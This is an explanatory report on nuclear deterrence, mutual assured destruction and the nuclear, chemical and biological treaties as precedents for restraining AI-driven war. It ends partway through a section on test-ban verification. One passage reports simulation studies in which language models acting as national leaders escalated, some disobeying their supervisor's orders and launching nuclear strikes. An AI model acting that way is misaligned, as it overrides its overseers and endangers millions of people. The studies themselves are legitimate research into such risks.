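# Nuclear deterrence and the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for preventing catastrophic war with AI

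## What is being compared with what?

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Governments have tried to keep it that way through deterrence and arms control. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it would lose more than it would gain. Arms control means any agreement that limits the making, holding, spread or use of weapons. Arms control treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and nearly every state belongs to at least one of them.

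Officials, researchers and company heads now propose to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) with methods from the history of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some want an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material is not used for weapons. Others want a treaty against the spread of dangerous AI, or a balance of threats between rival powers. Whether these proposals make sense depends on which danger from AI and which part of weapons history the proposer has in mind, and proposers often specify neither.

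### Three routes from AI to catastrophe

As of late 2026, AI models work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some forecasters therefore expect AI to take over AI research soon, which could make progress much faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up one company's research. Other researchers expect a much longer wait. In a debate the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

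The most immediate danger is that machines speed up decisions to use force, or make them. AI-assisted targeting, drone swarms and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once switched on) are already routine in armed conflicts, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The catastrophe would be a war between nuclear powers that neither government chose, not the use of these technologies in itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how such a war might start. A military AI system causes an accident, the other side mistakes it for an attack, and the system's owner can neither explain convincingly what it did nor promise that it will not happen again.

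Fujimoto and Benz also report experiments on how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as national leaders in a simulated world, with another model determining the consequences of each move. The leaders could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but most of the models produced a few extreme outliers, including nuclear strikes. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results from twelve newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now outdated, so they don't show how often a deployed system would escalate, but they are a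 reason not to assume that one would show restraint.

AI could also help someone build or use a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. In this case the AI acts as an adviser or laboratory assistant, and a human carries out the attack. Most of the worry is about biology. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* describes how AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are together increasing the scale, speed and accessibility of the life sciences, for good and ill. The user might be a state or a small group, and deterrence offers little against a small group that has no cities to threaten in return.

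The most speculative route is a lead in AI so large that one state could disarm another. A nuclear power deters attack because some of its forces would survive a first strike (an attack meant to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can use them) and could retaliate with a second strike. If a rival built superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, and used it to find every missile submarine, break into command networks, or design defences that stop the few missiles left, the threat of retaliation would no longer be credible. The leading state could then attack or dictate terms. Even the expectation of such a lead is dangerous, because a government that saw it coming would have a reason to act before it became decisive. Nobody has shown that AI can do these things, but leaders already talk as if it might. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety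 in Artificial Intelligence*, reports Vladimir Putin's prediction that whichever major state gets ahead in AI will in time dominate the world. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, addresses this danger in particular.

The remedies differ accordingly. A hotline between two capitals is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental war without limiting any weapon. It might stop a malfunction from leading to war, but it would do nothing to stop a terrorist with a capable chatbot.

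### Four precedents under one name

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may mean any of four quite different things.

People who cite nuclear weapons as a precedent may mean deterrence through the threat of retaliation, which needs no treaty and depends on both sides keeping their weapons. Its extreme form is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each of two nuclear states could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

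Or they may mean nonproliferation, which is keeping a weapon from spreading to more states or groups. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

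A third precedent is limits on the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to cap or cut particular weapons while each kept more than enough to destroy the other. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the purpose was to remove the weapons that made deterrence unstable. Such agreements support deterrence and were never meant to replace it.

Finally, bans are agreements that forbid a whole class of weapon. A ban works against deterrence, because a state cannot threaten retaliation with a weapon it has given up.

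Verification is an issue for all the treaties. Parties use inspections, records and sensors to check that an agreement is kept. Checking is harder when a technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military purposes. Uranium enrichment plants and vaccine laboratories are examples, and AI is dual use to an unusual degree.

The table gives the year in which states signed or adopted each of the main treaties. "About" marks a rounded count of parties.

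| Treaty | Year | Kind | What it forbids | Who checks | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | 1925 | Ban on use | Using chemical or biological weapons in war | No inspectorate; the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use | About 145 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Limit on spread | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members but five; helping others to acquire them | IAEA, in the states without nuclear weapons | About 190 |
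| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Ban | Developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons | Nobody; members may complain to the UN Security Council | 190 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Ban on one class of missile | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Each side inspected the other | United States and Soviet Union, later its successor states; collapsed in 2019 |
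| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Ban | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About 190 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | Ban on testing | All nuclear test explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force; almost 180 ratifications |
| New START | 2010 | Limit on numbers | More than 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on each side | Each side inspected the other | United States and Russia; expired February 2026 |
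| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Ban | Developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons | IAEA for civilian material; no body yet for disarmament | 75 |

The membership count for the Biological Weapons Convention comes from SIPRI; *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189. The convention does not explicitly mention use, but it reaffirms the Geneva Protocol, and its members declared in 1996 that use would violate the convention as well, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). No member has ever triggered the Security Council investigation that the convention allows, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

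The 2017 treaty in the last row of the table bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea) has joined it, as Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports. The NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined either. The 75 parties, and the 26 other states that have signed but not ratified, had no nuclear weapons to give up. South Africa had built some, but it dismantled them voluntarily long before the treaty existed.

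The 2017 treaty forbids threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them, so its members reject deterrence along with the weapons. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that their first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". Even sympathisers doubt that the treaty has influenced the nuclear-armed states. *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a statement to the same conference, says the treaty has not put adequate pressure on them.

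The INF Treaty was the closest the two largest nuclear powers came to a ban. They destroyed an entire class of missile under it but kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The only precedents for major powers agreeing to ban a whole type of weapon of mass destruction are the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. For simplicity, Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear policy as a proxy for chemical and biological weapons policy, so their comparison leaves those precedents out.

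The nuclear precedents are also weakening. When New START expired in February 2026, it left no binding limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, the president of the UN General Assembly said in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The last three conferences to review the NPT all ended without agreement. McNamara pointed out in 2024 that it was odd for nuclear arms control to return as a model for AI just as its own treaties were collapsing.

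### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then followed up the reference lists of the works selected. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw lessons from the nuclear domain. It excludes those that engage too little with any nuclear case or theory, make no recommendations, or argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

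These rules bias the sample. The last one excludes much of the debate about autonomous weapons, and so about machines that decide whether to use force. The rules also underrepresent writers who think the nuclear comparison is worthless, because such writers seldom write papers full of lessons from it, although Hatz does discuss these critics.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control. Ord (2022) points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. An AI developer therefore cannot count on a secret lead that leaves time for safety work at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of nuclear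 raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States proposed a version of this to the United Nations, known as the Baruch Plan. According to Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect the same response to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

In the second area, international security and strategy, most authors accept the term "arms race" for military applications of AI but not for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a model that combines the logic of nuclear rivalry with that of a patent race. In the model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Boudreaux and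 colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

The third area is international institutions and agreements, where the most popular proposal is "an IAEA for AI". Most of the analyses also stress the model's limits, since software is harder to monitor than uranium, and several authors would rather control the specialised chips that AI needs. The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, has the least to do with war. It borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations, for example the principle that a developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

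Hatz mainly concludes that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons overlook much of the comparison's value. The comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help describe even a new rivalry precisely. It also supplies warnings, and the differences help with these, because it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it makes bolder options respectable, since a diplomat can cite the physicist Niels Bohr, who proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and raise an equally drastic plan for AI without sounding absurd.

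This is a persuasive defence of studying the history, but a weaker defence of any particular policy. Borrowing the word "stability" from nuclear strategy does not make a standoff over AI stable. The plans of the 1940s are respectable precedents for proposing international control, but they did not achieve it. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from. The chemical and biological treaties at least add two more cases.

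## How does mutual assured destruction work, and did it keep the peace?

Most of the strategists who developed the theory of mutual assured destruction thought deterrence depended on which weapons would survive a surprise attack, and on whether the enemy believed that anyone would fire them. They denied that two hostile states with nuclear weapons deter each other automatically, though people often assume this.

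### A threat that has to survive the attack

The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the basic idea within a year of Hiroshima. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. He argued that a state that destroys its enemy's cities and loses its own a few hours or days later has gained nothing worth the loss, even if it wins the war. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, must now serve chiefly to avert them, and that the first step was to guarantee that the country could hit back.

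Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, was enough to deter an attack. He also thought it mattered little which side had more bombs. He worried far more about a monopoly, especially a hidden one. If states agreed to ban the bomb and one of them secretly cheated, it could attack without fear of retaliation, so Brodie wanted any ban to have safeguards that were practically 100 per cent effective, a standard no arms control treaty has met.

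Twelve years later Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that nuclear weapons deter an attack only if they can survive it. Many people believed by then that a few bombs on each side were enough to make war suicidal. One journalist had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put a bomber's chance of surviving an attack by those missiles at about one in a million, even if the ten aircraft were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites.

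Wohlstetter lists six requirements for delivering a second strike. The force's owner must be able to afford it and run it in peacetime without accidents. The weapons must survive the attack. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can choose when to strike and concentrate on whichever requirement looks hardest for the defender to meet. The public's confidence in American forces at the time was based on poor information. Many Americans believed that a third of the country's bombers were always in the air and ready for combat. According to congressional hearings in 1956, the bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, and some of those aircraft carried no bombs.

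A nuclear force that survives an attack deters only if the enemy expects someone to use it. The enemy has good reason to doubt this, because killing tens of millions of foreigners in retaliation would not bring back the cities already destroyed. The threat is even less credible when it covers an ally, because a government that retaliates on an ally's behalf invites the destruction of its own cities.

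The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a government can make a credible threat without convincing anyone that it would deliberately choose mutual destruction (Schelling, 1980). It only has to do something that might get out of hand. Schelling compared this with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over gives the other a reason to row. A limited war puts pressure on the other side in the same way, because it raises the chance of a general war that neither side wants.

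Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, also leaves room for mistakes. If a government threatens certain war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the government must either fight or lose its credibility. If it has instead created a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war, the odds are nineteen to one that both sides avoid it. But the risk has to be real for the method to work, so governments that use it often enough should expect an all-out war eventually.

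Fear of surprise attack can also reinforce itself. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players could end up at war this way. When each side's weapons are easy to destroy on the ground, each does better by striking first if war is coming. Each also knows that the other is in the same position, so a small suspicion on one side gives the other reason for alarm. Weapons that can survive an attack remove most of the advantage of striking first, which is why many strategists came to think that a state should want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe as well as its own.

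### How much destruction was enough

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, at first wanted to aim at Soviet military forces and spare the cities. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), and McNamara kept asking his aide William Kaufmann what the upper limit was. Destroying cities takes far fewer weapons than destroying missile silos. McNamara settled on "assured destruction", which he defined in the speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) as a highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise first strike.

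Officials took unacceptable damage to mean killing 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. According to calculations in the US Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, 100 one-megaton warheads, each more than 60 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the population, and destroy 59% of industrial capacity. Two hundred would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industrial capacity. Beyond that, each extra warhead did less and less additional damage for its cost.

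The standard was less scientific than it looks. In another memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, McNamara's department suggested 55 million dead and more than two-thirds of industry destroyed. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie", meant primarily to fend off the Air Force. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, said that planners never targeted cities as such, although strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians. MAD thus described the two countries' situation better than it described their war plans.

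Donald Brennan, an opponent of the doctrine at the Hudson Institute, another think tank, put "mutual" in front of "assured destruction" so that the initials would spell MAD, in 1969 by the magazine's account. In *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) pointed out that most victims of American retaliation would be innocent civilians, and argued that a government stuck with such a system should look for ways out of it. They also doubted that the doctrine would work. It assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, but the three could find no published Soviet work on strategy that contained the same idea. Soviet officials claimed that civil defence could hold deaths to 6–8% of the population. A leader who believed this might accept a war that Americans considered suicidal. The three admitted that the figure might be propaganda, but they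 were right that deterrence depends on how much damage the enemy expects.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much deterrence depends on warheads surviving a first strike. The force and its survival rates are invented. The requirement of 200 warheads is also assumed, though it matches the number that McNamara's analysts thought would kill about a fifth of the Soviet population.

A state has 1,000 warheads. It keeps 400 on submarines at sea, where 90% survive a surprise attack, and 600 on land, where 10% survive. Of the survivors, 70% reach their targets. The rest malfunction, or the enemy's defences stop them.

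| Where | Before the attack | Survival rate | Survivors | Arrive (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At sea | 400 | 90% | 360 | 252 |
| On land | 600 | 10% | 60 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 42% | 420 | 294 |

The state can still destroy its attacker, because 294 of its warheads would arrive and it needs 200. The submarines alone would be enough. Adding another 600 warheads on land would increase the number that arrive by only 42, about the same as adding 67 at sea.

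McNamara had made a similar comparison with real costs in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on land-based Minuteman missiles and $14.2 million on Polaris submarines. But after a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds still usable would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. The Polaris figure was the same for a light attack.

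The force in this example has two weaknesses. If the enemy learned to track submarines and their survival rate fell below about 56%, fewer than 200 warheads would arrive, which is why the Modern War Institute at West Point discusses whether AI could make submarines visible. The land-based missiles create a different danger. Of their 600 warheads, 420 would arrive if the government launched on warning, before the enemy's missiles landed, but only 42 would arrive if it waited out the attack. The government therefore has a strong incentive to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on sensor data.

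### Why a shield can be dangerous

Suppose that the enemy in this example builds missile defences that cut the share of warheads that arrive from 70% to 40%. The defences would be nearly useless against an intact force of 1,000 warheads, because 400 would still arrive, twice the number required. But if the enemy struck first and left only 420 warheads, 168 would arrive, fewer than the 200 required. The defences would therefore protect a state much better if it struck first than if it waited, and both governments would know this in a crisis.

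Even a state with no plan to strike first could start an arms race by building such defences, because its rival would add weapons to restore the margin. McNamara, for example, estimated that a very extensive Soviet missile defence would cost about $25 billion over five years, and he recommended getting through it with new submarine missiles and with decoys and similar devices for the land-based ones.

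Boylan and colleagues thought this argument assumed too much about Soviet behaviour. When the United States greatly strengthened its air defences in the 1950s, the Soviet Union did not significantly improve its bomber force in response. They wrote that if both sides spent their money on defences, the arms race would at least end with fewer people at risk. They cited McNamara's own estimate that defences costing $10–20 billion could cut American deaths in certain wars of the mid-1970s from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. But deaths would fall that far only if the Soviet Union did not build enough extra missiles to offset the defences, which was the point in dispute.

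In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each of them two defended sites, one around the capital and one at a field of long-range missiles. Each site could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), and the sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not form a regional shield. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards. The treaty banned defences at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers. Under a 1974 protocol, each side gave up one of its two sites. The Soviet Union kept the defences around Moscow, while the United States deactivated its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

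By signing, each country agreed to limit its defences so that the other's retaliatory missiles could get through. President Nixon accepted this because he had become convinced that extra offensive missiles could quickly overwhelm the defences of the time. The Soviet signature weakens the Hudson argument that Moscow would prefer a race in defences. It does not show that Soviet leaders had adopted McNamara's doctrine, since they may simply have doubted that they could build a defence that worked.

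The treaty did not stop the growth of offensive forces. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile, and limiting those numbers required other agreements. The United States withdrew in June 2002 so that it could build defences against small attacks by other states. In January 2025 President Trump announced a larger effort, the "Golden Dome for America" (Perry World House, 2026). Nuclear deterrence has lasted more than twenty years without the treaty, but this does not prove the treaty was unnecessary, because nobody has yet built a defence that could stop a large Russian attack.

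### Rival explanations for the long peace

No two great powers have fought a major war against each other since 1945, unless China was already one when its troops fought the Americans in Korea. Mutual assured destruction cannot explain the whole period, because it did not yet exist for roughly the first two decades, although nuclear weapons did. In *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) judged that in the late 1950s and early 1960s the United States could still have struck first and kept the damage from Soviet retaliation tolerable.

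General Thomas Power, a former commander of Strategic Air Command, attributed the absence of nuclear war to this overwhelming American superiority. This fits the early years, but it does not easily explain why there was still no war in the 1970s and 1980s, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

The political scientist John Mueller gave nuclear weapons much less credit. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the Second World War had already made another one unthinkable for the major powers. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor and a fifth-floor window. The higher jump is more horrible to imagine, but a reasonably contented person will do neither. Mueller thought that a cautious Soviet Union and a satisfied United States would have avoided war even without nuclear weapons. Brodie had already given the best reply in 1946.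 He wrote that revulsion against war was probably deeper and more widespread in the 1930s than ever before, yet it did not prevent war, because some leaders and their general staffs thought aggression would do them little harm. That is very hard to believe when the enemy has nuclear weapons.

The peace may also be largely due to chance. Aaron Clauset, in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), analysed wars since 1823 as if they came from an unchanging random process. Such a process sometimes produces long quiet spells. The current spell would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant change.

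Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) addresses the narrower question of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the target cannot explain why the United States did not use one against North Vietnam or, in 1991, Iraq, since neither had nuclear weapons. Tannenwald studied American decisions from 1945 through the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, and found that officials increasingly regarded nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do. Some officials in the 1950s complained about this attitude and tried to change it, which is good evidence that it already constrained them.

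For many people, the aversion to using nuclear weapons is partly a military calculation. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) gave Americans invented news reports about a planned strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. Support for a nuclear strike rose when the report gave it a better chance of success than a conventional strike. Presidents may feel differently, since they would have to give the order. A very strong taboo would also be a problem for deterrence, because it would make the threat to retaliate harder to believe.

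### What the statistics can show

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing pairs of states, year by year, in which both, one or neither had them. The the analysis allowed for other influences, such as distance and relative power. Pairs of nuclear states were far less likely to go to war with each other, although they had more disputes short of war. War was more likely where only one state had nuclear weapons.

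Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged Rauchhaus's findings in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). His estimate implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. The figure was absurdly large because the data contained no wars between such states, and an ordinary regression cannot sensibly estimate an effect when the outcome never occurs in one of the groups. Using a method designed for this problem, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war.

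"Not significant" here means that the data cannot settle the question, and more refined methods will not change that. Carlisle Rainey reanalysed the same case in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016) and showed that the answer depends heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions about plausible effects. Nine nuclear-armed states make only 36 pairs, and many of these, such as Britain and France, had no reason to fight anyway.

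### Four close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the submarine's captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to prepare the weapon, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him down. Others who served in the flotilla have questioned parts of this account.

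On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars and concluded that the alarm was false, because these showed no attack.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction before he could be sure.

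On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway whose flight resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated the case that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to authorise a nuclear strike, and then saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

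Analysts disagree about how close each of these incidents came to war. The 1995 incident happened when relations were good, and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. The last three involved the danger in the worked example, in which a government that fears losing its land-based missiles has only minutes to judge a warning. In 1979 and 1983, people correctly judged the warnings to be false because they had another source to check or a reason to doubt the warning system.

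### War beneath the nuclear threshold

According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a nuclear policy blog, Brodie also foresaw that the bomb might prevent direct attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to war. Glenn Snyder, another American strategist, developed this idea in 1965 into what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a small war.

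The standard exception to the claim that nuclear states never go to war with each other is the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil on the Indian side. India fought to retake the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered the air force not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July 1999 under American pressure. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic catalogue of wars, counts the conflict as a war because it met the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. It is also an example of how nuclear states limit a war once it has begun.

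India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two countries then fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. The conflict quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory, according to Perry World House. A ceasefire ended the fighting on 10 May.

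The two episodes fit the paradox, but they also fit a less comforting theory. Paul Kapur, in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), pointed out that India has the stronger conventional army. If nuclear war were out of the question, Pakistan would have good reason not to provoke India. Kapur argued that Pakistan could take the risk because India feared that a large counter-attack might lead to nuclear use. This is Schelling's rocking boat, which works only if the boat can tip over. On this reading, the fighting of 2025 shows two governments accepting more risk than they did in 1999, not that conventional war between nuclear states is safe.

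### Separating deterrence from luck

Schelling warned against reading too much into survival. Someone who lives through one round of Russian roulette has not learned that the game is safe. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second state with the bomb. If that chance were 4% a year, the world would have had less than a 5% probability of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years to 2026, so the record is real evidence against a risk that high. The probability is 46% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1%, so the record favours the lower of these two risks by only about two to one. Over a century, however, a 1% annual risk gives a 63% chance of nuclear war, while a 0.1% annual risk gives about 10%.

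Individual crises are better evidence than the total. Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war in October 1962, and both made concessions to avoid it. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Deterrence worked here as Brodie described, on leaders who had time to think about the consequences. It had much less effect aboard B-59, where a tired captain could not tell whether war had already begun. The Soviet navy had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba, and Arkhipov happened to be on B-59.

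## What did nuclear treaties limit, and how were they checked?

Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons by treaty since the year after Hiroshima. Most of the agreements that worked limited things such as explosions in the air, missile silos and civilian uranium, which outsiders could check without learning too much else. No treaty has covered all of a nuclear power's warheads.

### The Baruch Plan

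In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. Consultants led by Oppenheimer then wrote a plan for the US State Department. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants thought inspection alone would fail. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and other raw materials for bombs, run the mines and refineries, and itself carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

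The plan would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. Where a country may lawfully have an enrichment plant, inspectors must work out what it is for.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, changed it to leave most mining and refining to private companies and to treat violators more harshly. In his speech to the commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift punishment for any state that broke the rules, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working.

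Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states first banning atomic weapons and destroying them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

The order mattered because each stage of Baruch's plan would have disadvantaged one side more than the other. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium and thorium it had. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Soviet leaders also considered it dangerous to give foreign inspectors wide access to their country. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have told the Americans enough without looking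 like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

Papers from Stalin's archive show that Moscow became slightly more willing to accept inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council.

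Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto was probably a mistake. It gave Moscow an easy objection and gained little because, as Wallace pointed out, other states could go to war with a violator whatever the Security Council decided. A better negotiator would still have faced a Soviet leader who wanted the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building one. Gromyko was speaking with hindsight, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Many American officials also saw little reason to trade away their monopoly, which they expected to last for years and which ended with the first Soviet test in August 1949.

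### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators had more success when they pursued narrower agreements. By the late 1950s the public in many countries feared radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests. A ban on tests in the air looked easy to check, because such explosions are very hard to hide. Underground tests were harder to check because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

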